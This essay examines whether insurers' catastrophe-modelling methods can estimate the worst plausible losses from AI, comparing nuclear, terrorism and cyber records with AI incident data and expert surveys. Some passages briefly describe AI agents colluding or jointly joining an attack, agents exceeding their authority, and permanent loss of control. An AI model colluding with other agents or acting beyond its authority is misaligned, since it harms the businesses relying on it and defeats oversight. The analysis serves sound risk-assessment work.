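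This doesn't show that the models failed, because an insurer's solvency depends on more than its estimate of the 1-in-200-year loss. An insurer can fail despite an accurate estimate if it charges too little or buys too little reinsurance, and it can survive with a poor estimate if no large storm arrives.

### Reactor accidents

Nuclear power offers a better test because hundreds of similar reactors have run for decades. Engineers estimate reactor accident rates with probabilistic safety assessment, the method that Wisakanto and colleagues adapted for AI. The engineers start with an event such as a broken pipe, trace how each safety system could work or fail, and multiply the probabilities along each path. The main result is the core damage frequency, the expected number of core-damaging accidents per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year).

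*Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (Sornette, Maillart and Kröger, 2012) reports that most computed core damage frequencies for light-water reactors, the most common type, fall between one per 10,000 and one per 100,000 reactor-years. By then, the world's reactors had run for 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years. Core damage had occurred at Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011, which makes three events, or five if the three damaged Fukushima reactors are counted separately.

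At the highest computed rate, the expected number of events is 1 to 1.5 and the chance of three or more is between 8% and 19%, so the record doesn't rule out that rate. At the lowest rate, the chance of three or more is at most 1 in 2,000.

The method seems to have done worse at predicting large releases of radioactivity. Engineers calculated that these would be about ten times rarer than core damage, so even the highest rate implies an expected total of only 0.1 to 0.15 releases. At least two occurred. If the estimates were right, the chance of that was about 1% or less. But one of the two was at Chernobyl, a Soviet reactor of a different design. Without it, one release remains, and the chance of at least one was roughly 10% to 14%. Sornette and colleagues warn that such small numbers can't support broad conclusions.

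Sornette and colleagues also compared the sizes of losses, using a database of 99 events at nuclear facilities from 1952 to 2009 that killed someone or did more than $50,000 of damage. The losses followed a Pareto tail with α of about 0.7, which implies that one in 25 of the events above $1 billion would exceed $100 billion. The curve that engineers computed in the 1970s for 100 reactors has a much thinner tail, and Sornette and colleagues conclude that it underestimates the frequency of losses above $1 billion by a factor of about 100. Some of the gap could be because the database covers many kinds of nuclear facility, while the curve covers only reactors.

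After Chernobyl, the rate of incidents fell by roughly 70%, but the distribution of losses showed no significant change between the years before Three Mile Island, the years up to Chernobyl and the years since. Better engineering seems to have prevented many incidents without making the remaining ones any less likely to grow. With only 99 events across the three periods, the comparison could have missed a moderate change in the tail. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) considers the objection that operators learn from accidents, so that old losses describe an industry that no longer exists, and responds by modelling how the event rate has changed over time.

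#### Which steps failed

Safety assessments usually treat a nuclear plant as a closed system with a single reactor. At Fukushima, the Tōhoku earthquake and tsunami led to core damage in three reactors at one site. If each reactor has a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage in a year and the three are independent, the chance that all three suffer it in the same year is 1 in a trillion. If one tsunami can disable them all, that chance may be close to 1 in 10,000.

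Sornette and colleagues also blame the way the assessments handle cascades, in which one failure sets off others. In their simple model, an incident grows like the spreading software fault in the lognormal example, with a probability β of breaking through each safety barrier. If each breach doubles the damage, a β of 0.62 produces the observed α of 0.7 and a 1 in 128 chance that damage grows a thousandfold. That chance falls to 1 in 1,024 if β is 0.5 and about 1 in 9,500 if β is 0.4. An error of about 0.1 in β changes the chance of a disaster by a factor of eight or nine, and few engineers could estimate β that precisely.

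Even the worldwide accident record can't test the estimate for a particular plant. *Is Core Damage Frequency an Informative Risk Metric?* (2021) points out that "core damage frequency" is used for both the whole fleet's past record and the prediction for one reactor, which will suffer core damage at most once. Suppose 90 reactors have a rate of 1 in 100,000 and ten neglected ones have a rate of 1 in 1,000. The fleet's average rate is then about 1 in 9,000, roughly eleven times the typical reactor's, although every individual estimate is correct.

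Risk assessments are most likely to misjudge neglected nuclear plants. *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*, a critique by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, objects that the assessments assume full compliance with safety requirements, although more than a thousand violations are found each year. It adds that they also assume plants have no design problems and that ageing does no damage.

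### What insurers charged for nuclear accidents

Trout and colleagues are more optimistic about forecasts of nuclear risk. They write in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that by the 1970s, insurers could rate nuclear incidents with "remarkable accuracy" despite having very little data. They cite a December 2025 article by Trout, whose longer study, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, gives the evidence in its appendix.

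That evidence comes from a 1981 study of how utilities could pay for dismantling reactors. According to Trout, the study inferred from premiums that insurers were assuming one serious accident in about 400 reactor-years. The Rasmussen Report, commissioned by the US government and published in 1975, estimated one in 20,000. Trout adds that a 1992 retrospective by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission showed the insurers' figure was more accurate.

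The world record gives a less flattering answer.

| Source of the rate | Reactor-years per core-damage accident | Accidents expected in 10,000–15,000 reactor-years |
|---|---|---|
| Insurers' premiums | 400 | 25–38 |
| Rasmussen Report | 20,000 | 0.5–0.75 |
| Later safety assessments | 10,000–100,000 | 0.1–1.5 |
| Actual record | 2,000–5,000 | 3–5 |

The insurers' rate was 5 to 12.5 times too high, and the Rasmussen Report's was 4 to 10 times too low. Overestimating is the safer error for an insurer's solvency, but the insurers' estimate was no more accurate than the report's.

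The insurers' estimate fits the early record better. Just after Three Mile Island, the American record was roughly one core-damage accident in 400 reactor-years. One accident in exactly 400 would match the insurers' rate, whereas the Rasmussen rate gave only a 2% chance of an accident in that time. But a single event is weak evidence, and the 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from 1 in 72 reactor-years to 1 in 16,000.

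Premiums are also only an indirect guide to what insurers believed. The 1981 study appeared two years after Three Mile Island, so it supports a claim about the 1970s only if insurers had set the premiums before the accident. Premiums also cover more than expected claims. Suppose insurers charge $400,000 a year for $160 million of cover. If all of the premium goes towards claims, this implies one full payout in 400 years. If a quarter goes towards expenses and the insurers expect to refund a third of the rest, it implies one in 800. The American nuclear pool did make refunds of that size, returning in 1983 37% of the premiums it had collected in 1973. Allowing for refunds would bring the insurers' implied estimate closer to the worldwide record, but it also shows that the 1-in-400 figure is weak evidence of what anyone actually estimated.

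The premiums are least informative about severity because insurers sold only capped cover. *Capping Environmental Liability* (2000) examines the Canadian cap of $75 million per accident. Under that cap, an operator's expected liability is the average of min(q, 75), where q is the damage in millions of dollars, so an accident that does $75 billion of damage counts the same as one that does $75 million. According to the article, the cap is below any plausible estimate of the worst-case damage. Trout notes that the US nuclear pool's maximum cover has barely risen since 1957 after inflation. Even perfectly accurate premiums would show only that insurers could price the lower part of the loss distribution.

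Insurers have been better at telling safer plants from more dangerous ones. The American pool inspects each site and adds surcharges based on an engineering score. Trout reports that this score correlates with the regulator's reports and with a separate safety index the industry usually keeps private.

The industry's confidence had rested on much weaker evidence. Three years before the Three Mile Island accident, Deitchman and King (1976), who were insurance brokers, wrote in *Risk Assessment and Nuclear Insurance* that nuclear power's safety record had justified insurers' early faith in it. But even if accidents happen on average once every 400 reactor-years, there is a 61% chance of 200 reactor-years without one.

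### Terrorism

Before September 2001, American insurers usually included terrorism in standard commercial policies at no extra charge, in effect pricing the expected loss at zero. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion, out of roughly $80 billion in total damage. The price of each dollar of cover at Chicago's O'Hare airport then rose more than 275-fold. At least one of the airport's two prices was badly wrong, unless the danger had suddenly grown by that much.

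Trout calls this a failure to foresee an "unknown unknown", a risk that insurers hadn't considered at all. He contrasts it with known unknowns such as reactor accidents, which he thinks they price well. The distinction is useful but easier to draw afterwards. Insurers knew about terrorism, since earlier attacks had caused losses in the hundreds of millions of dollars, but they hadn't foreseen a loss perhaps a hundred times larger. If analysts label a risk "unknown" whenever it ruins insurers, insurers' record on known risks will always look good.

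Insurers model terrorism, and the Treasury requires them to estimate the cost of a hypothetical attack in its annual data call. The United States has not had an attack on the scale of September 11 since. The chance of going 25 years without one is 88% if such attacks happen once in 200 years on average and 60% if they happen once in 50, so their absence is only weak evidence for the lower rate.

The exercises do show whether insurers know what they cover and can calculate what they would owe. Carpenter and colleagues say the Treasury checks the totals each year against similar estimates from the states. They also report that the risk analytics firm Moody's is developing a tool to sort the losses into the required categories, which they take as a sign of maturity. But if most insurers adopt the same tool, their results will agree even where the tool is wrong.

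Accurate answers to the Treasury's questions could still leave out most of the loss. Trout and colleagues cite estimates that the September 11 attacks cost about $150 billion in 2026 dollars, including $42 billion for property and $14 billion for deaths. Most of the rest came from fear, which changed how people spent money. A model with perfect figures for deaths and property would have included only 37% of the total.

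### Cyber incidents

In 2017, the NotPetya malware spread between companies around the world and cost insurers about $3 billion. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers worldwide, and estimates of the insured loss range from $400 million to $1.5 billion. Trout has collected published estimates of what a cyber catastrophe could cost, several of which predate one or both events.

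| Year | Loss measured | Basis | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Insured, worldwide | Undefined probable maximum loss | £20 billion |
| 2015 | Economic, United States, over five years | Chosen scenarios | $1,024 billion |
| 2018 | Economic, financial sector worldwide | 1-in-100-year loss | $270–350 billion |
| 2019 | Insured, United States | Chosen scenarios | $23.8 billion |
| 2023 | Insured, United States | 1-in-250-year loss | $30 billion |
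| 2023 | Economic, United States, over five years | Chosen scenarios | $1,100 billion |

NotPetya cost insurers roughly a tenth of the 2014 estimate. Even if every claim from the CrowdStrike outage had been American, insured losses would have been at most 5% of the 1-in-250-year figure for the United States. Both losses were far below the modelled tail, so they cannot show whether the tail estimates are accurate.

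Trout nevertheless concludes that insurers price catastrophic cyber risk fairly well. The loss ratio for American cyber insurance was only 32.4% in 2017, and premiums stayed stable after NotPetya and, according to early reports, after CrowdStrike. This supports the conclusion for ordinary claims and medium-sized events. It is weaker evidence about NotPetya, because the drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion, nearly half the insured total, on its property policies. The cyber loss ratio would not include that loss.

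Cyber loss ratios rose sharply in 2020 and 2021. Trout attributes this to the pandemic, when criminals exploited the sudden move to remote work, and counts it as a failure to price pandemics. The ratios later returned to normal, which supports his explanation. But insurers still paid those claims under cyber policies, so a model of cyber losses should include whatever causes them.

The table also shows how hard it is to tell whether modellers agree. Trout thinks the estimates may differ by no more than a factor of ten once they measure the same thing. The two insured losses for the United States, $23.8 billion and $30 billion, are close, but the cyber insurance market grew between the two estimates, so the later one may imply that a catastrophe would hit a smaller share of the market. The two losses above $1 trillion are closer still, but one describes an attack on the power grid and the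 other an attack on a payments system. Both also come from Lloyd's and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies, so neither independently confirms the other.

### Parts of an estimate that can be checked

A fairer comparison, which doesn't require a disaster, is to give several modellers the same portfolio and ask each for the 1-in-200-year loss. If one answers $2 billion and another $18 billion, at least one of them is wrong by a factor of three or more, because no true value could be less than a factor of three from both. There is reason to expect wide gaps for cyber losses, since an adviser at the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter, quoted in Actuarial Review, says that vendors of cyber models "often have quite different views". Agreement would be less informative, because modellers who share data and assumptions will also share mistakes.

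Loss given the event is easier to test, since medium-sized events provide evidence every few years. After the CrowdStrike outage, a modeller could enter the number of affected customers and the length of the interruption, then compare the modelled loss with the claims. Loss estimates published after the outage still differed by a factor of almost four. An error of that size would carry over into the modelled loss from any larger outage, which could add further errors if repairs took weeks instead of days.

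Such a test should include the wording of the policies. Many property insurers thought they had excluded pandemics until courts ruled otherwise after COVID-19. The CrowdStrike outage likewise highlighted that cyber policies could cover accidental interruptions.

If analysts date their scenario lists and keep the old versions, anyone can also check after each large loss whether an earlier list included it. The COVID-19 pandemic comes close to a natural experiment on whether listing a scenario helps. Trout reports that life insurers, who plan for epidemics and must hold capital against them, came through it fairly well. Property insurers had not foreseen long lockdowns and lost heavily on business interruption. Having the scenario on the list explains only part of this difference, because life insurers also had historical data on epidemics, which made their task easier.

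Scenarios that never happen are harder to evaluate. In the 1990s, insurers expected older software to fail when the year changed to 2000, so they excluded the resulting losses from many policies and pressed customers to fix their systems. The date passed without a catastrophe. The scenario may have been exaggerated, or the repairs may have worked, and the loss record would look the same in either case.

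## Whether the estimates hold for AI harms

A synthetic loss catalogue assumes that event rates and the range of losses stay fixed. Next year's hurricanes will probably resemble those of the past century, but the AI systems in use three years from now may have little in common with today's. To estimate a worst plausible loss from the catalogue, an analyst also has to model which failures happen together, find some evidence about the tail of the loss distribution, and measure every loss as a finite amount in the same unit.

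### Changing rates and losses

Trout and colleagues compared an index of AI incidents, drawn from sources such as public databases and lawsuits, with an index of AI usage, drawn from sources such as message counts and business spending. From 2023 to 2025, incidents roughly doubled each year while usage grew roughly 4.5-fold each year, so incidents per unit of usage fell by about 80% over the two years.

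Trout and colleagues think the technology has become more reliable and users have learned where it works. They also warn that the data are too noisy and cover too short a period for strong conclusions, and that the indices combine very different events. A simple count of incidents grew more slowly. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's total rose from 179 in 2023 to 307 in 2024 and 453 in 2025, according to IT-Online's *Reported AI losses understate true risk* (2026), an article about a report by the insurer Allianz Commercial. Those are increases of 72% and then 48%.

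The 1-in-200-year loss depends on the total number of events, so it can grow even while each use of AI becomes safer. The table shows how quickly a 1-in-200-year loss becomes more frequent if its rate doubles every year. The last column assumes that every loss also doubles in size each year and that severity has a Pareto tail with α = 1, so doubling all losses doubles the share of events above any fixed amount.

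| Years from now | Event rate doubles yearly | Event rate and losses both double yearly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 200 years | 1 in 200 years |
| 1 | 1 in 100 years | 1 in 50 years |
| 2 | 1 in 50 years | 1 in 12.5 years |
| 3 | 1 in 25 years | About 1 in 3 years |

The chance of at least one such loss over five years is about 2.5% if the rate stays constant and about 14% if it doubles each year. Nobody knows whether catastrophes are becoming more frequent at the same pace as ordinary incidents. Developers may fix common errors first and leave the rare ones, in which case the falling number of incidents per use would be weak evidence of how often catastrophes occur.

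Trout and colleagues also argue that the worst incidents are getting worse. In 2022, an Air Canada chatbot invented a refund policy, and the airline had to honour the discount. In 2025, Google faced a lawsuit over AI search results that allegedly cost the solar company Wolf River Electric tens of millions of dollars in contracts. Trout and colleagues expect that some current wrongful death cases could each settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars.

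These are selected examples, not a list of each year's largest loss. The largest loss also tends to rise with the number of incidents, even if the severity distribution stays the same. With a Pareto tail of α = 1.5, four times as many incidents typically produce a largest loss about 2.5 times as big. The increase from one discounted fare to tens of millions of dollars is far greater, so the examples suggest a real change, although the larger figure is still an allegation.

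*CENTRY* (2026) defines AI risk as expected harm over a stated period and notes that this risk varies with how and where people deploy a model, so it is not a fixed property of the model. An analyst can account for some of this variation by estimating the frequency of events per unit of usage and multiplying by forecast usage. At the growth rates above, frequency per use falls by 56% a year while usage rises 4.5-fold, so the overall rate doubles. This method is better than assuming a constant rate, but the analyst must forecast two fast-changing quantities.

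### Failures that happen together

If the three largest model providers account for over 80% of deployments, as Trout and colleagues report, the largest accounts for more than a quarter of deployments. If an insurer has 10,000 customers who each use one model and choose providers in the same proportions as the market, a failure at the largest provider would affect more than 2,600 of them at once.

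Counting each provider's customers may still miss some shared causes of failure. According to the Allianz report described by IT-Online, many AI systems also share training data, cloud infrastructure and data centres, so two providers could fail together. *How Insurers Are Responding to AI Risks* (2026), from the American research organisation RAND, identifies five ways AI could cause accumulation losses across different kinds of insurance.

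Market share indicates how far a failure could spread, but not how often one will happen or whether every customer will be harmed. Trout and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers tried to extract copyrighted text from several companies' models. The models were similarly capable, but the results varied widely, apparently because the companies used different safeguards. A weakness in one provider's model may therefore be absent from the others, and customers can add their own safeguards. Partial dependence is therefore more realistic than complete dependence. As in the 100-firm example, partial dependence can leave the 1-in-200-year figure unchanged until the shared failure becomes frequent enough.

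AI agents can also fail together. Trout and colleagues describe a study in which two agents each correctly recognised a scam but then agreed with each other instead of checking independently, which left them overconfident about the safety of the system they oversaw. Larger groups could do more damage. Suppose 700 of 1,200 agents under test join the same attack. If each agent had acted independently with a 1% chance of joining, we would expect about 12 to join, and the chance of 40 or more joining would be less than one in a billion. Each agent may have been likely to join on its own, or the agents may have influenced one another. We can't tell which from the number of agents alone, but in both cases a simulation should sample the whole group's behaviour before sampling each agent's.

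A fluctuating event rate has a similar effect. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) simulates agents whose rate of harmful actions varies over time. The chance of at least one harmful action is 41.2%, compared with 42.3% at a constant rate equal to the average, but the tail is heavier because the harmful actions bunch together.

For example, suppose events happen once a year on average, but half of all years have a rate of zero and the other half have a rate of two. Only 43% of years then have any event, compared with 63% at a constant rate of one, but 7% have four or more, compared with 2%. An insurer could easily mistake a run of years without events for evidence of low risk.

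### Why incident databases cannot calibrate the tail

Public databases list more than a thousand AI incidents, but they seldom give a loss in dollars. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analyses 1,498 incidents from the MIT AI Incident Tracker, which rates each one from 0 to 5 for ten kinds of harm. For direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents are rated 1 and only ten are rated 5. The ratings are ordinal, so a 5 is worse than a 4, but the scale doesn't specify by how much.

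To calculate the ratio of the worst loss to the mean, an analyst would have to assume how much the loss grows with each step up the rating scale. If each step adds the same amount, the worst financial harm is three to six times the mean. If each step multiplies the loss by ten, which fits the ratings equally well, the worst harm is 35 to 148 times the mean. These ranges allow for any ratings that the remaining 322 incidents could have.

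A severity rating may also measure the wrong kind of harm. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 75 autonomous-vehicle incidents from 2014 to 2025, using severity ratings based on an assessment of national security impact. They acknowledge that this is a poor proxy for physical harm. The ratings classed 96% of the incidents as negligible or minor, three as substantial and none as severe, even though the incidents included fatal crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot in 2016 and an Uber test car in 2018. An analyst who fitted a curve to these ratings would miss those deaths.

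Even the number of incidents can be misleading. California requires companies that test autonomous vehicles to report their collisions. Abraham and colleagues compared these reports with the AI Incident Database, which is based on news coverage, and found that the monthly counts had a correlation of only 0.12. They also used each source separately to sort the months into phases, such as rapid expansion. The phases matched in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. After the robotaxi company Cruise suspended operations in October 2023, its collisions fell almost to zero, but the news-based measure of risk rose because of the press coverage.

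*RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) grouped 264,776 news reports into 54,386 AI incidents. The number of reports per incident approximately followed a power law in the upper tail, with an exponent of about 2.53. Nearly 30% of incidents had a single report, and the largest had 151. This exponent can't be used as the tail exponent of losses, because the amount of coverage may not reflect the size of the loss. A chatbot's embarrassing remark may get a great deal of coverage, while a $50 million loss that a company doesn't publicize may get none.

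Insurance claims put a dollar value on some AI harms. According to IT-Online, Allianz Commercial is tracking AI-related claims worth millions of euros, from cases that could cost the insurance industry about $100 million in total. AI would not yet rank among the top 20 causes of loss for commercial insurers. The true total may be higher, because insurers may record AI losses as cyber, crime or product liability claims without identifying AI as a cause.

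Even with better records, estimating the worst losses would require extrapolating far beyond the data. Trout and colleagues class losses above $50 billion as "societal-scale", beyond what private insurers could normally cover. If insurers eventually have good data on losses up to $100 million, that threshold will still be 500 times higher. If losses above $100 million have a Pareto tail with α = 0.7, the value found for nuclear accidents, 1 in 77 of them would exceed $50 billion. With α = 1, the share would be 1 in 500, and with α = 1.5, it would be 1 in 11,000.

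Analysts also need to agree on how much of a loss to attribute to AI. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, defines incremental loss as the loss with AI minus the loss that would have happened without it. If criminals use AI to steal $10 million and would otherwise have stolen $7 million, the incremental loss is $3 million. A regulator deciding whether to restrict the AI system needs that figure, but an insurer that covers the theft needs the full $10 million. A database that mixes incremental and total losses will give the wrong distribution of losses for both purposes.

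### What experts expect

Where records are missing, analysts can ask experts. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 AI experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and revise their answers. Over three rounds, the experts estimated how severe 24 kinds of AI risk would be over the next five years. Harm counted as catastrophic, the highest category, if it involved, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or damage to society on a similar scale, such as a global collapse of democracy.

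The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome if organisations and governments add no new AI-specific safeguards. In that scenario, they put the chance at 21.5% for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as designing weapons, and 16.6% for competition between developers. With practical safeguards, they still put five risks above 10% and all 24 above 5%.

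An analyst could turn these answers into event rates. At a constant rate, a 21.5% chance over five years is about one event every 21 years. Adding up the rates for different risks is harder because the risks may overlap. The chance of at least one catastrophe by late 2030 would be more than 85% if the 18 risks were separate and independent, but could be as low as 21.5% if they overlapped completely. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge some overlap, since an AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

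The answers also don't measure how far losses exceed the threshold. A $100 billion outage and human extinction both count as catastrophic on this scale. If losses above $100 billion have a Pareto tail, one in 1,000 of them would exceed $10 trillion with α = 1.5, and one in ten would with α = 0.5. The survey is equally consistent with both values, so it can't be used to estimate the worst plausible loss. Different harms in the top category may not be equivalent either. Saeri and colleagues suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million.

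Saeri and colleagues describe the percentages as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies, and warn that small changes to the severity scale could move a risk across the 10% threshold. The survey is good evidence that many specialists take very large losses seriously, but much weaker evidence that such losses will happen at the stated rates, because the discussion could have made the experts agree without making them more accurate.

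### Harm that cannot be undone

The method fails for human extinction. Extinction can happen only once, so there is no long run of years over which losses could average out, and nobody would be left to receive a payment. Trout and colleagues say no institution can insure against it, though they think insuring related but smaller disasters might help control the risk.

An analyst can still assign extinction a dollar figure, but that figure then dominates the mean. Suppose the four-scenario catalogue, with its expected loss of $3.3 billion a year, also included extinction at a rate of once in 100,000 years. Extinction would add $5.4 billion a year if it were valued at $543.5 trillion, as Stix and colleagues estimate, or $800 billion a year if each of 8 billion deaths were valued at $10 million. The 1-in-200-year loss would stay at $100 billion either way. The ratio of the largest loss to the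 mean would therefore depend almost entirely on a guessed rate and a contested value of life rather than on evidence about AI.

Permanent loss of control raises a different problem if people survive it, because the harm continues without end. Economists usually make an endless series of yearly losses finite by discounting, which gives less weight to losses further in the future. A constant loss of L a year at a discount rate of r is worth L/r today. A loss of $1 trillion a year comes to about $33 trillion at a rate of 3% and $100 trillion at 1%. This calculation covers lost income but not people's lost say over their own future, and there may be no amount of money that would compensate them for that.

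According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a paper from a technical workshop, experts often disagree about both the structure of catastrophic AI scenarios and the values of their main parameters. Widening the range for each parameter doesn't correct the estimate if the scenario has the wrong steps.

Safeguards that make ordinary errors reversible can widen the gap between the average loss and the worst one. In simulations from *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk*, reviewing agents' actions reduced catastrophic harm in proportion to the strength of the review. Making actions reversible left the irreversible part of the tail unchanged. This second result is nearly true by definition, but it means that a falling average loss is no evidence that the worst loss is falling too. For example, if backups and undo functions cut the mean loss from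 $10 million to $2 million and the worst loss stays at $10 billion, the maximum-to-mean ratio rises from 1,000 to 5,000.

### Where the method is on firmer ground

The method suits service outages better, because they have a measurable start and end, and short ones happen often enough to provide data. Insurers already sell cover for similar events. Willard (2026) reports in *AIG launches parametric cloud outage insurance working with Parametrix* that one such policy launched in August 2026. Parametric insurance pays a preset amount when a measured event occurs, so the insurer mainly needs to know how often outages last beyond the agreed time and doesn't need to estimate each customer's actual loss. Long outages at a model provider still require extrapolation, but the analyst can at least check the part of the curve that covers short ones.

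Cyberattacks have a longer record of claims, and companies can usually restore their systems afterwards. The main weakness of estimates based on past claims is that AI may change how often attacks succeed. Trout and colleagues point to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model unveiled in April 2026 that can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser. Past claims are therefore a better guide to the cost of each interruption than to the number of future interruptions.

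Liability claims produce dollar figures through settlements and court awards. According to Trout and colleagues, American consumers filed about 800 AI-related lawsuits in 2025, up 140% from 2024. RAND finds that AI litigation is concentrated on intellectual property, so these cases will provide less data on injuries or physical damage. Dedicated AI insurance is also becoming available. The insurer Cowbell plans to sell an AI liability policy to small and medium-sized American businesses from January 2027, according to National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*. Claims under the policy could eventually provide loss data on AI agents that exceed their authority or expose confidential information.

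None of this means that insurers can price the extreme tail of these harms. They don't have to, because their policies have low limits, as in nuclear insurance.

### The dispute over unprecedented events

Gen Re, a reinsurer, argued in August 2026 that insurers cannot estimate a distribution for events that have never happened. It uses an example from the economist Daniel Ellsberg. If one of the 20 marbles in an urn is amber, the chance of drawing it is 1 in 20, and anyone can work out a fair price for a bet on it. If the marbles' colours are unknown, the chance of drawing amber could be anything from 0 to 1. Gen Re likens the failure of a widely shared foundation model to the second case. A computer model will still produce a price for that risk, but only by assuming a distribution that nobody has estimated.

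Gen Re would limit the loss through the contract instead. In its invented example, an insurer has 10,000 cyber policies, each with a $2 million limit, and collects $150 million a year in premiums. Attackers corrupt an AI coding assistant that 4,000 of the policyholders use, so that it inserts a hidden weakness into their software. The insurer's maximum loss, calculated without probabilities, is 4,000 × $2 million, or $8 billion. If the policies pay no more than $100,000 each for losses from a shared software supplier, the maximum falls to $400 million, about 267% of a year's premiums.

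Policy limits protect the insurer but don't reduce the harm. If each of the 4,000 businesses lost $2 million, they would bear $7.6 billion of the $8 billion themselves. A government therefore could not use the limits to estimate the worst plausible loss to society. The $400 million figure also depends on the insurer knowing which suppliers its customers share. If all 10,000 businesses shared a supplier the insurer didn't know about, it would owe $1 billion, or 667% of its premiums.

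Gen Re accepts that analysts can estimate the loss from a defined scenario, so its objection is strongest against probabilities and doesn't affect the loss figure for any one scenario. But the severity distribution depends on how often each scenario happens relative to the others, so the objection undermines the quantiles and the mean. The absence of past events provides a little information about these rates. An event that happens at least once a year on average has at most a 5% chance of not happening in three years. Three years without one therefore make such high rates unlikely, but are too few to distinguish once in ten years from once in a thousand.

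Carpenter and colleagues address the same difficulty in their proposal for an AI data call, published the same month, though they don't mention Gen Re. They argue that writing and costing scenarios would be very useful even if the loss estimates were noisy, partly because it prompts people to think of countermeasures. They add that many AI catastrophes would cause familiar kinds of damage, since a bioweapon or a cyberattack harms people and businesses in much the same way whether or not AI helped to create it. They concede that AI catastrophes could be far larger than terrorist attacks, and that one AI catastrophe could set off others.

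The point about countermeasures is convincing because it doesn't require accurate numbers. A hospital that simulates a week without its AI supplier can prepare a fallback whether the estimated loss is $1 million or $10 million. But a noisy estimate may not always be better than none. An insurer that would otherwise stay out of the market might sell $5 billion of cover because a model estimated its worst loss at $500 million.

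Carpenter and colleagues also point out that people thought terrorism was uninsurable in the autumn of 2001, and that insurers now cover it throughout the United States. But the government agreed to pay much of any very large loss, so the market's recovery doesn't show that insurers learned to estimate the largest losses.

Carpenter and colleagues expect underwriting to calm exaggerated fears of AI by giving less weight to implausible disasters. The Treasury's existing data call could not do this because it doesn't cover frequency. Copying it exactly for AI would mean publishing a series of large loss estimates without probabilities, which might alarm people more. Insurers would also have to estimate frequencies, which Gen Re considers impossible.

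Trout and colleagues combine parts of both approaches. They recommend that insurers exclude losses from failures at upstream model providers for now, while risk modellers develop formal scenarios for single points of failure, concentrated supply chains and harm that emerges when many agents interact. To apply the exclusions, insurers would need good technical logs to prove that a fault began with the model provider. The scenarios would be more useful if they included loss quantiles, which an insurer could use even without agreement on how often such events occur.

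In *AI Catastrophe Risk*, CyberCube, which models cyber losses for insurers, sorts AI events into six families, including failures of AI output, physical damage, attacks on AI systems and the failure of a shared supplier. It also considers how losses could accumulate across kinds of insurance. This classification helps analysts find gaps in a scenario list, but a simulation also needs an event rate and a range of losses for each family.

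*R-BED* recommends that analysts report a value at risk or an expected shortfall only when they have a defensible loss distribution. Otherwise, they should report severe scenarios and bounds rather than invent a tail figure. By this rule, an insurer could probably report a 1-in-200-year loss for cloud outages of a few hours, but only a scenario loss and a ceiling for the corrupted coding assistant. AI-enabled cyberattacks are harder to classify, because insurers have years of claims from cyberattacks but very few from attackers with the newest AI models.
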